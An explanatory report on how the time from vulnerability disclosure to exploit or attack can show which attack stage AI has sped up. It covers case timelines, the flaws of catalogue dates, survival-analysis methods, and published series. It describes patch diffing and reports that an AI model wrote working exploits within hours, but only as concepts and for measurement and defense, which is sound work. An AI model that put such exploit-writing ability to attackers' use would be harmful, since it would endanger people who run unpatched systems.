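# What the time from vulnerability disclosure to working exploit shows about where AI speeds up cyberattacks

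## The stages of an attack and the question the delay can answer

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers meant to prevent, such as reading private files or running commands on another person's computer. Before a flaw does any harm, someone has to find it (discovery), someone has to write code that exploits it (weaponization), and someone has to use that code against real targets and gain something from it (operations). For most of the history of computing, this work required skilled people, who were scarce. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now do much of it.

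Nobody keeps a public record of how long attackers spend on each stage. For many flaws, though, we know the day the flaw became public and the day someone first published an exploit for it or used it in an attack. Researchers have long measured the delay between these dates to judge how quickly defenders must act. The delay can also help test where AI has sped attackers up, if we know what work it includes.

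### From the code to the attack

React is a popular free software library for building websites. Release 19.0 had a flaw in the part that runs on the web server, and it was still there in release 19.2.0. Anyone on the internet could use the flaw to run code on an affected server without logging in. Security researcher Lachlan Davidson found it and reported it on 29 November 2025. This was discovery in the strict sense, which means finding a flaw that nobody has pointed out to you.

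According to React (2025), the report went to Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports, and Meta's staff confirmed the flaw the next day. By 1 December the developers had a patch, a software change that removes the flaw. They worked with hosting companies on temporary protections for two more days, then released the patch and announced the flaw together on 3 December. Researchers who report a flaw commonly give the vendor a fixed period before they publish details, usually 90 days according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026).

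The disclosure came with a CVE record, CVE-2025-55182. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, an international system that gives each public flaw a standard identifier and a publication date. An authorised issuer, often the vendor, typically reserves the identifier when it accepts a report and publishes the record when the flaw becomes public. The record is short, and Murphy and Stone (2025) write in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that customers can tell from the advisory whether they are affected, but that it typically leaves out a full technical explanation, partly to make the attacker's job harder.

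An attacker can often get the missing detail from the patch by comparing the software before and after the fix and working back from what changed to the flaw. This is called patch diffing. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls the patch a roadmap to the bug. Patch diffing is part of weaponization because the vendor has already shown the attacker where to look.

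Weaponization often produces a proof of concept first, which is an input or program that triggers the flaw, perhaps only by crashing the software. A working exploit also gains access, runs code or raises the user's privileges. Turning a proof of concept into a working exploit can take a lot of work. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a crash may give the attacker no useful control, and that an exploit that is reliable on a test machine may still fail against a hardened target. Market prices reflect this. In 2024 one broker reportedly offered $5–7 million for undisclosed iPhone exploits, a price for exclusive, working access rather than for a bug alone.

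Davidson held back his exploit code for the flaw, which came to be called React2Shell, to give people time to patch. On 4 December, Davidson (2025) warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many of the "proofs of concept" already circulating were false because they worked only on sites whose developers had deliberately opened dangerous functions to visitors. A genuine one began to circulate about 30 hours after disclosure, and Davidson released his own several hours later, so from then on attackers could copy a working exploit instead of writing one.

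Operations cover everything after the exploit works: choosing targets, delivering the exploit, moving through a network and profiting. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a case report from JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response centre, describes what happened to one server. On the afternoon of 5 December an intruder installed cryptocurrency-mining software. Other intruders added backdoors over the next two days, and more than 100 internet addresses sent requests that looked like attempts to exploit the same flaw. The break-in was discovered on the evening of 7 December, when a user reported that someone had defaced the website.

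Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities draw on evidence of such attacks. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps the best-known one, often called KEV, and adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Few flaws are added. Mosk finds evidence of exploitation within two or three months for about 1% of the flaws published since January 2024.

An organisation ends the danger from the flaw itself when it installs the patch. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) note in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, their study of vulnerability timelines, that this date is not public. The patch gap is the time during which attackers can study a fix that some systems still lack, and it can be long. The WannaCry worm spread through Windows computers in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch. In the same year Equifax, the US credit bureau, patched most of its systems within days of a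 warning in March but overlooked one old web application, and intruders got in through it in May.

The order of events varies, and a patch can become public before the flaw is disclosed. A researcher at the security firm Theori used an AI code-analysis tool to find Copy Fail, a flaw that had been in the core of the Linux operating system since 2017 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). According to UCLA's timeline (2026), the maintainers received the report on 23 March 2026, the patch entered the public source code on 1 April, and disclosure came on 29 April. A working exploit was public within 24 hours, and there were reports of attacks by 30 April. CISA's catalogue listed the flaw on 1 May, according to Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431*. The attackers needed about a day, counted from disclosure, but they could have been reading the patch for four weeks before that.

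### What the delay contains

The word zero-day has more than one meaning. Xiao and colleagues use it for a flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about; other writers mean a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Mosk's definition is the practical one for measuring delays because it uses only dates. If the first public evidence of an attack appears on or before the day the CVE record appears, the case is a zero-day. If the evidence appears after that day but within a set window of 30, 60 or 90 days, Mosk counts it as n-day exploitation. More loosely, an n-day is any flaw that is public, and usually patched, but still present on some systems. Infosecurity Magazine called Copy Fail a zero-day, but the first reported attacks came after disclosure, so it was an n-day by Mosk's definition.

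With an n-day, someone else has already found the flaw and published it. The disclosure-to-attack lag is therefore roughly W + O + C, where W is weaponization, O is operations up to the first attack, and C is the wait until some attacker decides the flaw is worth the trouble. The disclosure-to-exploit lag ends at the first public exploit or proof of concept, so it includes W and the exploit author's decision to publish. A zero-day attack also requires discovery (D), so it takes D + W + O + C.

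We could calculate D by subtraction if we could time both kinds of attack from the start, but there is no record of when zero-day attackers began to search. In the classic measurement, recounted by Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, for 312 days on average. That figure measures how long the attacks went on before disclosure, not how long attackers took to find the flaws. Bilge and Dumitraş also found that the volume of attacks rose by as much as five orders of magnitude after disclosure, so most attackers had evidently lacked either the knowledge of the flaw or the code to use it.

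What researchers can compare is how the two kinds of attack change over time. A speed-up confined to one stage should leave its own pattern:

| Stage that AI speeds up | Delay after disclosure (n-days) | Attacks before disclosure (zero-days) |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | No direct change | More if attackers find the flaws, fewer if defenders find them first |
| Weaponization | Shorter, both to the first exploit and to the first attack | More, because each secret flaw costs less to use |
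| Operations | Shorter to the first attack, unchanged to the first public exploit | More |

Discovery is harder to interpret than the other stages because defenders also search for vulnerabilities. Mosk studied large US firms that had early access to an Anthropic model able to find flaws. These firms disclosed far more vulnerabilities than before, and a smaller share of them were already under attack at disclosure. Mosk treats the decline in that share as suggestive because only thirteen firms had access.

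The separation is imperfect for other reasons too. An attacker may start from the patch before the CVE record appears, as was possible with Copy Fail, and then the measured lag understates W. When a researcher publishes a working exploit, W drops to almost nothing for everyone who comes later, whether or not AI was involved. A patch can also point attackers to similar flaws that it doesn't fix. Murphy and Stone describe how Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, in 2025, and Chinese state attackers were exploiting a similar, unpatched flaw in the same product days later. The dates make the second flaw a zero-day, but the attackers already had a strong hint about where to search.

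C is the hardest term to determine, because attackers do not need any particular flaw, or any flaw at all. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of breaches, in which attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of cases, by abusing passwords and other credentials in 22% and by phishing in 16%. If attackers can get in more easily with a stolen password, they may leave a flaw unused for months, however easy it is to weaponize.

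### Latency and capacity

A stage can be a bottleneck because it is slow, so that any single attack takes a long time to prepare (a limit on latency), or because attackers can work on only a few flaws at once (a limit on capacity). If ten exploit developers each need three weeks per flaw, about the average that Murphy and Stone cite, together they finish about 170 exploits a year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, counts 89,749 CVE records in the first ten months of 2026. Most of those flaws are of no use to an attacker, but the developers would still have to choose among the rest.

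If AI lets each developer run ten such jobs at once without making any of them faster, output rises to about 1,700 exploits a year, but the first exploit still takes three weeks. The lag hardly changes for the most attractive flaws, which the developers would have taken first anyway, but more flaws come under attack. A study that looks only at the median lag can therefore miss a large gain in capacity, so it should also count exploited flaws. The lag can also overstate how long an exploit takes to develop. When capacity is short, developers leave less attractive flaws for later, and a lag of six months may consist of a long wait and two days of work.

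Murphy and Stone think that attackers' capacity was the main limit before AI. There were more flaws and poorly defended companies than trained attackers had time to exploit, and nearly every step needed people, from choosing a target to moving through its network. Their evidence is indirect. For instance, they cite research on the internal workings of the Conti ransomware group, which was advertising for skilled staff. This points to a shortage of labour across the whole operation, not specifically in weaponization.

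### Three answers and what depends on them

Researchers now give three answers to what AI has changed. Xiao and colleagues argue that weaponization was the constraint, because exploit development depended more than any other step on scarce expertise, and that AI has removed that constraint. In their experiments, Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Mosk's firms used, produced working exploits within hours. The second answer is that AI has mainly changed discovery. This fits the public records collected by Lbath and colleagues, in which the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026 while the time from disclosure to attack barely changed, although the researchers cannot tell how much of the rise is due to AI. The third is that AI has sped up discovery, weaponization or both, but attack records do not show it yet because other constraints still limit attacks, such as the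 labour of operations, or because attackers already have easier ways in. Lbath and colleagues leave this open as well, since attackers may not yet use the new systems at scale, or may use them in ways the catalogues miss. A falling delay would not by itself show which answer is right. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the EU's product-security law, draws on a series in which the median delay has dropped to zero days, and warns that the data do not prove AI was the cause.

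The answer affects how to test AI models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that they mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the best models had not already saturated. It concluded that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploit development, but that its practical advance in finding flaws was uncertain because spending on the search had risen at the same time. The existing tests cover the right stage if attackers mainly lacked exploits, but if they mainly lacked undisclosed flaws, a high score reveals little about how much a model would help them.

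The benefit of restricting AI models also depends on which stage is the bottleneck. AI developers set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards, and in April 2026 Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. If weaponization is the bottleneck, holding back a model that turns patches into exploits gives everyone who runs the software more time to install the patches. If discovery is the bottleneck, restricting access helps by letting vendors search their own code first, which mostly benefits the customers of vendors with access. Neither benefit lasts long, since models that anyone can download reach the scores of closed models on security benchmarks about eight months later, according to Lbath and colleagues.

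## Choosing the dates and computing the delay

To find out which stage has changed, an analyst subtracts one date in a flaw's history from another. The hard parts are choosing dates with the right stage between them, learning what the recorded dates stand for, and summarising thousands of delays when most flaws are never attacked.

### The dates and the stages between them

Seven dates are useful: when someone discovered the flaw, when the vendor received a report, when a patch came out, when the flaw became public, when the first public exploit appeared, when the first attack took place, and when a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction v6* (November 2020) traced the order of events for 473 flaws from 2019 that attackers had exploited. Only 16% followed the most common order, and more than half already had exploit code when the CVE record appeared.

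| Interval | What happens in it | Stage it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Report to patch | The vendor confirms and repairs the flaw | None of the attacker's stages |
| Patch to disclosure | Attackers can study the fix before users hear of the flaw | Weaponization, if anyone looks |
| Patch to first attack | An attacker works back from the fix, then picks and hits a target | Weaponization and operations |
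| Disclosure to first public exploit | Someone writes an exploit and decides to publish it | Weaponization |
| Disclosure to first attack, when positive | Weaponization, operations and the wait until an attacker takes an interest | Weaponization and operations |
| Disclosure to first attack, when negative | Attacks go on while the flaw is not yet public | Usually discovery, but not how long it took |
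| First public exploit to first attack | Attackers pick up ready-made code and choose targets | Operations |
| First attack to catalogue listing | Someone detects the attack and reports it | None of the attacker's stages |

To measure weaponization, the delay should start on the date an attacker could first have begun work, which in a case like Copy Fail is the date of the patch. The time from public exploit to first attack measures operations separately from exploit writing only if attackers wait for public code.

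### One flaw, several delays

Ivanti's Connect Secure is a device that employees use to reach their company's network from outside. On 11 February 2025 Ivanti released a version that fixed what it took to be an ordinary product bug. On 3 April it disclosed that the bug was a critical flaw, CVE-2025-22457, which let outsiders run code on the device without logging in. Attackers were already using it, according to Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025). Wolfram, Edie and colleagues at Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, dated the earliest attack they had seen to mid-March. In *Ivanti Releases Security Updates for Connect Secure, Policy Secure & ZTA Gateways* (2025), dated 4 April, CISA announced that it had added the flaw to its catalogue. On 10 April Rapid7 reported that one of its researchers had got a full exploit to work and that this had not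 been trivial.

If we take 15 March to stand for "mid-March", the same flaw yields these delays:

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (11 February) | First known attack (about 15 March) | +32 |
| Disclosure (3 April) | First known attack (about 15 March) | −19 |
| Disclosure (3 April) | CISA's announcement of the listing (4 April) | +1 |
| Disclosure (3 April) | Rapid7's exploit (10 April) | +7 |
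| Patch (11 February) | Rapid7's exploit (10 April) | +58 |

The delay of −19 days makes this a zero-day by Mosk's date-based definition, but the attackers probably didn't discover the flaw. SecurityWeek reported that Mandiant thought it likely they had studied the February patch and realised that the bug was worse than Ivanti believed. If so, they weaponized a flaw that the vendor had already fixed, they needed at most about 32 days to do so and launch an attack, and an analyst who counts zero-days as a sign of discovery would wrongly credit them with finding it. *UNC5221 Exploits Ivanti Connect Secure Zero-Day to Deploy TRAILBLAZE and BRUSHFIRE*, Larsen's summary of the same investigation, uses "zero-day" in the title and "n-day" in the text. Both labels are defensible, because "zero-day" counts from disclosure and "n-day" from the patch.

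The delay of +1 day is worse, since it has the wrong sign. An analyst who had only CISA's catalogue would conclude that attackers had used the disclosure to build an attack within a day. Other databases have the same problem. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has an "exploited" entry for this flaw timestamped 4 April. The entry comes from a news channel's Telegram post, which dates the attacks to mid-March.

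Rapid7's exploit came 58 days after the patch and seven days after the disclosure on 3 April. Seven days is probably closer to the time the work took, because outsiders had little reason to look for a serious flaw in the patch before the disclosure. Two related Ivanti products were not due to receive their patches until 19 and 21 April, so for their users disclosure came before the patch.

The average delay can also change sign depending on the starting date. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found in an older study that public exploits appeared on average 37 days after the patch but 23 days before the CVE record. The same exploits could therefore have been used to claim that attackers were slow or that they were ahead of everyone.

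### What the public dates are made of

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, made the most thorough check on these dates. They gathered all 3,758 flaws for which their database held evidence of exploitation as of 3 November 2026. For each flaw, they looked for the earliest dated evidence of each event in CVE records, vendors' advisories, several exploited-vulnerability catalogues, and reports of attacks and exploits.

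They could date the disclosure of 98% of the flaws and a public exploit for 36%. They found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7%, or 590 flaws. The rest may also have patches. For about a quarter of them, the records contain a link labelled as a patch, but the CVE format has no field for the day a fix came out. None of the 3,758 flaws had a date for the report to the vendor. About a tenth had a "discovery" date, but nearly all of these dates came from the Linux distributor Red Hat and record when Red Hat learned of the flaw. More than half of them fall after the public disclosure. The CIRCL data therefore can't show when flaws were discovered.

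Almost every flaw in the collection has an attack date, but for most of them, 2,401 in all, the earliest evidence is a catalogue listing, so the date shows when the flaw was listed rather than when it was attacked. Only 875 dates come from first-hand detections, nearly all by honeypots, which are decoy computers that record attempts to break into them. Another 343 come from Telegram posts sorted by a language model, whose error rate nobody has measured.

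Catalogues also add flaws in batches. CISA listed 287 on 3 November 2021, the day its catalogue opened, and the import of one organisation's honeypot history added 324 on a single day in 2023. Of the attack dates, 1,041 fall on days when a catalogue listed or imported a backlog. A flaw that attackers had used since 2015 could therefore enter the data as first exploited in November 2021. Such batches can make the median delay fall from one year to the next even if attackers behave exactly as before, because flaws published before the catalogue existed must have long delays, while newer ones can have short delays.

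Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set the batch days aside. Among the remaining flaws, the evidence of exploitation came after disclosure in 2,389 cases, by a median of 298 days, and before disclosure in 69 cases, by a median of about four days. They also compared exploitation with patching, which is what a defender most wants to know:

| Flaws with both an attack date and a patch date | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 590 |
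| Attack date falls on a batch day | 135 |
| Both dates fall on the same day, so the order is unknown | 89 |
| Patch evidence came first (median gap 188 days) | 307 |
| Exploitation evidence came first (median gap 7.6 days) | 59 |

In the 59 cases where the attack date comes before the patch date, the 7.6-day gap mostly measures the time from a catalogue listing to a distributor's update. The attack date is a catalogue listing date in 50 of these cases, and 42 of the patch dates are for Red Hat's packages, which may come out well after the original developers' fix. The gap therefore doesn't show that attackers who strike before the patch have a week's head start.

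An earlier version of the measurement was much less accurate. On 28 October, a program that collected data for the CIRCL database was still storing entries from Exploit-DB, a public archive of exploit code, as observed attacks. These entries supplied 2,225 of the 5,620 attack dates, or 40%. After Bonhomme and Dulaunoy reclassified them as proofs of concept, the number of flaws apparently attacked before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. They also found that one catalogue had filled in 375 of its listing dates with the moment the CVE record appeared. If they had accepted those dates, the final count of flaws attacked before disclosure would have been 157 instead of 69, with most of the extra attacks appearing to precede disclosure by a fraction of a second. Both errors made attackers look faster and inflated the count that people most often read as evidence of discovery.

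The disclosure date can be wrong too. *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026) points out that CVE records do not capture the day a flaw became public. This critique of a popular tracker of the same name is by a researcher who works on a commercial vulnerability database. One identifier from 1999 covers a flaw in the Sendmail mail server that was public in 1983, and an identifier can arrive ten years after disclosure. If a record is late, the measured lag is too short and may turn negative, so an old public flaw can look like a zero-day. A late catalogue listing makes the lag too long, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

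CISA's catalogue also omits many exploited flaws. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a comparison of methods for ranking vulnerabilities, warns that a flaw may have been exploited even if it is not in the catalogue. In March 2026, Jericho counted 1,536 flaws in CISA's catalogue and 6,810 exploited flaws in the commercial database.

### Dating attacks from network traffic

A researcher who has stored internet traffic can later search it for attacks that nobody recognised at the time. Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023), in *The CVE Wayback Machine*, did this for the two years from March 2021. They ran about 300 rented servers at a time in Amazon's cloud. Each server accepted any connection, recorded whatever the visitor sent first and never replied. After about ten minutes, a new server with a new address replaced it, so the system listened on some 30,000 addresses a day and five million over the study.

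The researchers then ran the stored traffic through the rules that security products use to recognise known exploits. Vendors usually write such a rule only after a flaw becomes public, but a researcher can apply it to traffic recorded months earlier. When a match predated the rule, they inspected the traffic by hand, and they dropped flaws whose rules had raised false alarms. This left 146,000 exploit attempts against 63 flaws published during the study.

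For 10% of the 63 flaws, the first attempt came before publication. CISA's catalogue included 44 of the 63, and for 26 of those the servers recorded an attempt before the listing. In about half the cases, the attempt came more than 30 days before the listing. Some of that lead was unavoidable because the catalogue opened eight months into the study, but Pauley and colleagues also attribute it to administrative delay. The lead is a rough estimate of how much time using a listing date can add to the real lag.

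They also found that a public exploit came before the first attempt for only 39% of the flaws. For most flaws, then, the first attacker used their own code, or at least code that the researchers' sources had not yet recorded as public. Of all attempts, however, 95% came after a public exploit. The earliest attackers evidently do their own weaponization, while the great majority copy public exploits. A disclosure-to-exploit lag therefore doesn't measure either group's speed exactly, since it can be longer than the time the best attackers need, and for everyone else it is mostly a wait for someone to publish an exploit.

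Traffic gives better dates than a catalogue does, but for a narrower set of flaws. The servers could detect only attacks sent over the network to Amazon addresses in a visitor's first message. An espionage group that quietly broke into a few Ivanti devices would probably never have contacted these servers. The traffic also dates attempted attacks, which may not have succeeded. 63 flaws over two years are too few to show whether the delay was changing.

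### The median, the mean and the zero-days

Once the dates are sound, the next decision is how to summarize many delays in one number. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) examined 75,807 flaws with CVE records over six years and found public exploit code for 3,164 of them. Among those, the median time to publication of the exploit was two days and the mean was 91.

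The median and the mean are both correct. Half of the exploits appeared within two days and add almost nothing to the mean of 91 days, so the slower half must have taken about 180 days on average. The median describes a typical flaw with an exploit. The mean depends heavily on a minority of old flaws for which somebody published code years later, and a few more of these can move it by weeks.

The median also has little room to fall, because it was already two days in a 2020 study, before language models could write useful exploits. If AI now cut the time needed for every exploit by 90%, the median would fall by less than two days, while delays in the slower half would shrink from months to weeks. Faster weaponization would therefore be easier to see in the slower part of the distribution, for example in the delay by which three quarters of the exploits have appeared.

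Bonhomme and Dulaunoy measured nominally the same interval, from disclosure to first public exploit, and got a median of 610 days. They included only flaws with evidence of attacks, some of them many years old. They also relied on their own sources to date exploits, so an exploit posted elsewhere on the first day would not count until a copy turned up in one of those sources. The difference between 610 days and two days clearly doesn't show that exploit writers slowed down, but people often compare series with different sources, and the mismatch is seldom so obvious.

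Zero-days cause a different distortion, because an average that mixes their negative delays with the positive delays of n-days describes neither group. WithSecure's *Time to next exploit* (2025) notes that none of CISA's catalogue, the CVE programme and the US National Vulnerability Database records whether a flaw was a zero-day. Analysts have to infer it from dates, with the risks that the Ivanti case illustrates. Some then exclude zero-days, some include their negative delays in the average, and some replace those delays with zero, as the Zero Day Clock does before taking a median.

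A larger share of zero-days can lower the median delay even if attackers get no faster at exploiting public flaws. Suppose that the delay from disclosure to exploitation for n-days always follows an exponential distribution with a median of 100 days, and that every zero-day counts as zero. If 20% of exploited flaws are zero-days, the median over all exploited flaws is 68 days. If the share rises to 40%, the median falls to 26 days, and at 50% it reaches zero. A median of zero means only that at least half of the exploited flaws in the data had a delay of zero or less.

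Rounding can also bring the median delay down to zero. Many sources give only the day, so an exploit that appeared ten hours after disclosure can get a delay of zero. *Certifying Ghosts* attributes its median of exactly zero partly to such rounding. It is cleaner to report the share of zero-days separately from the delays of the n-days, as Bonhomme and Dulaunoy do.

### Recent flaws and the false fall

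Most published figures leave out flaws that no one has exploited, which have no attack date. For recently disclosed flaws, the data therefore include only short delays, because there hasn't been time for long ones. A flaw disclosed five years ago can appear with a delay of four years, but one disclosed six months ago can appear only if its delay was under six months.

An artificial example shows how large the effect is. Suppose attackers exploit every flaw eventually, the delays are exponential, and the true median is 300 days in every year. The share exploited by day *t* is then 1 − 2^(−*t*/300). If we watch a group of flaws for *T* days and keep only those exploited by then, the median *m* of that group is the day by which half of them had been exploited:

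1 − 2^(−*m*/300) = ½ × (1 − 2^(−*T*/300))

For *T* = 180, the share exploited is 34%. Half of that is 17%, and 17% of all the flaws come under attack within about 81 days. Other periods work the same way:

| Time watched | Share exploited so far | Median delay among those exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 98.5% | 294 days |
| 3 years | 92% | 267 days |
| 2 years | 81% | 226 days |
| 1 year | 57% | 145 days |
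| 180 days | 34% | 81 days |

The median for these groups would fall smoothly from 294 days to 81 by year of disclosure, even though the attackers in the example never changed. The drop would be steepest at the end, just when AI models became capable of writing exploits. The distortion is worse in real data for a year in progress, because that year's newest flaws have been public for only a few days.

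Statisticians call the cause right-censoring. If nobody has exploited a flaw by the end of the study, we don't know the delay, but we do know that it is longer than the time we have watched. Discarding that information is a mistake, which survival analysis avoids. Medical researchers developed the method for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

The central quantity is the survival function S(*t*), here the probability that a flaw has no recorded attack by day *t* after disclosure. Plotted against time, it gives a survival curve, which starts at 1 and steps down as attacks occur. The usual way to compute it is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) applies to the time that software projects take to resolve known flaws:

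S(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) over all days *t*ᵢ up to *t* on which attacks began

Here *d*ᵢ is the number of flaws first attacked on day *t*ᵢ, and *n*ᵢ is the number still under observation and not yet attacked just before it. Suppose a study follows ten flaws. Attackers hit one on day 10. Two others became public only 60 days before the study ended, so they drop out on day 60 without an attack, and seven remain. Attackers hit one of these on day 100 and another on day 200. The estimated share of flaws not yet attacked by day 200 is 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6, or about 0.64, so an estimated 36% come under attack within 200 days. Dividing three attacks by ten flaws would give 30%, which is too low because it assumes that the two recent flaws were safe for the full 200 days. Keeping only the three attacked flaws would give a median delay of 100 days, although most of the ten had not come under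 attack.

*Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026), a study of how fast developers fix flaws in the core of Linux, uses a coding rule that applies here unchanged. Each flaw gets a time and a marker. If the event has happened, the time runs to the event and the marker is 1. Otherwise, the time runs to the end of the study and the marker is 0. The median is the day on which the curve first drops to 50%, as *Original Sin of npm* (2026) explains in a study of flaws in JavaScript packages. In the artificial example, the curve for flaws watched for 180 days ends at 66%, so the correct report is that the median is longer than 180 days. The older groups also stand at 66% on day 180, so the false fall disappears.

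The estimate assumes that flaws which drop out early would have fared like those that stay. This assumption fails if recent flaws are of a different kind, or if new sensors catch attacks that older ones missed. The estimate also cannot handle negative delays, so zero-days have to be removed first and reported as a separate share. The curve then starts with the flaws not known to have been exploited by the day of disclosure.

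### Flaws that nobody ever exploits

Unlike in the example, attackers never exploit most real flaws. These flaws should stay in the calculation as censored cases, each recorded with the length of time it has been observed. Leaving them out brings back the bias, and assigning them an arbitrary large delay makes the result depend on the number chosen.

If flaws with no known exploit stay in the data, the survival curve levels off far above 50%. Householder and colleagues found that about 4.1% of flaws had public exploit code within 365 days, so a survival curve for public exploits would still be at about 96% after a year. A median delay therefore exists only for the few flaws that attackers or exploit writers pick. *Certifying Ghosts* plots survival curves by year of disclosure, but only for flaws that someone eventually exploited. Each curve must then fall to zero, and the curve for an unfinished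 year must do so within months, so the method itself produces part of the earlier drop in recent years.

The practical remedy is to compare the share of flaws exploited within a fixed period. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), which introduced a widely used method for predicting attacks, set the period at 12 months after the CVE record appeared and included only flaws that its sources had covered for the full 12 months. This excludes the most recent year, which is the year of most interest in a study of AI. Mosk's windows of 30 to 90 days can include flaws from a few months ago, but they would not show whether attacks that used to take two years had begun to take one.

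The share of flaws exploited within 90 days also depends on how many flaws are disclosed. Lbath and colleagues found that the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. If attackers ignored the additional flaws and went on as before, the share would fall by more than half, while the count of exploited flaws would stay the same. An analyst who saw only the share might conclude that attackers were becoming less effective.

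Growth in disclosures causes another problem if the analyst groups flaws by the date of the attack, because it lowers the median delay. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), for example, covers the 495 flaws the security company added to its catalogue in the first half of that year, regardless of when they became public. When disclosures grow, a larger share of the flaws available to attack are new, and flaws attacked when new have short delays. In the 300-day example, if the number of disclosures doubled every year, the flaws attacked in any given year would have a median delay of about 165 days. A single year of doubling would lower the median by less.

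In VulnCheck's data, the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of CVE publication (zero-days) fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43%, while the median delay fell from 120 days to 80. A smaller share of zero-days should have raised the median, so the delays after disclosure must have become shorter in these records. More young flaws may explain some of that. But they should also have raised the share of zero-days, which fell, so something else changed as well, either in what attackers did or in what VulnCheck could see.

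### A checklist for any published figure

1. Name the two events. "Time to exploit" can end with a published exploit or with an attack, and it can start from the patch, the real disclosure or the CVE record. If the publisher's own definitions differ from page to page, do not use the figure.
2. Ask what share of the attack dates are catalogue listings and whether the analyst removed batch days. Treat a listing date as the latest possible date of the first attack.
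3. Check whether a patch was available before the clock started. If it was, a negative delay does not show that the attackers discovered the flaw.
4. Look for the zero-days. The analyst may have left them out, averaged them in or set them to zero, and a change in their share can move the median without any change in speed.
5. Write down three counts: the flaws disclosed, the flaws with a public exploit and the flaws exploited. A delay that covers only the last group says nothing about how likely an attack is.
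6. Find out whether the groups follow the year of disclosure or the year of the attack. With groups by attack date, a surge in disclosures shortens the delay.
7. Make sure that the analyst watched every group for the same length of time or used a survival curve that includes the flaws without an attack. If not, disregard the latest two or three points of a falling series.
8. Ask for more than one statistic. The share exploited within 7, 30 and 180 days is more informative than a median or a mean alone.
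9. Check when each source began. A new catalogue or a new network of honeypots can change the delays overnight.

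## Reading the published series since 2018

Most claims about how fast attackers now exploit new flaws go back to one of five sources. Mandiant's average delay covers flaws from 2018 onward, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates the latest value at −7 days. The website Zero Day Clock, which explains its method in *Methodology*, reports a median that falls from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to zero for those from 2025. Rapid7 (2026) declared that "the predictive window has collapsed" when its median dropped from 8.5 days to 5. But VulnCheck finds that early exploitation has hardly changed, as do Lbath and colleagues.

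These sources cover different flaws and time different events. The table also includes a check on the EU's vulnerability database from *Certifying Ghosts*.

| Series | Flaws covered | Delay starts | Delay ends | Statistic and values | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Flaws it knows attackers exploited (138 for 2023) | Patch | First known attack | Mean: 63 days (2018–19), 44 (2020–21), 32 (2021–22), 5 (2023), −1 (2024), −7 (2025, estimate) | Mixes zero-days with n-days |
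| Zero Day Clock | Exploited flaws, by year of CVE identifier | CVE publication | First exploitation record, or exploit code for some older flaws | Median: 771 days (2018), 68 (2021 and 2022), 5.3 (2023), 0.5 (2024), 0 (2025 and 2026) | Delays too long for old flaws, too short for new ones |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | 1,632 flaws in the EU's exploited list | CVE publication | Listing | Median: 202 days (2021), 24 (2022), 5 (2023), single digits since | Recent years lack late listings |
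| Rapid7 | New, severe flaws with confirmed exploitation | Publication | CISA listing | Median: 8.5 days (2024), 5 (2025) | Few flaws, and listing dates instead of attack dates |
| VulnCheck, share | All flaws newly added to its catalogue | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Exploited by publication day: 23.6% (2024), 28.93% (2025), 23.43% (first half of 2026) | Depends on how many old flaws it adds |
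| VulnCheck, count | Flaws published in the period | CVE publication | First evidence of exploitation | Exploited within 31 days: 196 (2024), 194 (2025), about 200 (first half of 2026) | Depends on who is looking for attacks |
| Lbath and colleagues, attacks | Flaws that CISA listed within 90 days | CVE publication | CISA listing | Median: 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026 | Cannot show slow attacks becoming faster |
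| Lbath and colleagues, exploits | Flaws with public exploit code | CVE publication | First public exploit code | Median: 1 to 2 days (2020–25), 5 (2026) | Little room to fall |

### How Mandiant gets to −7 days

Mandiant counts the days from a patch's release to the first attack it knows of, so an attack before the patch gives a negative number. The average was 63 days for flaws from 2018 and 2019, 32 for 2021 and 2022, and five for 2023, according to SC Media's *Zero days account for most exploited bugs last year* (2024). Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives averages of −1 day for 2024 and −7 for 2025.

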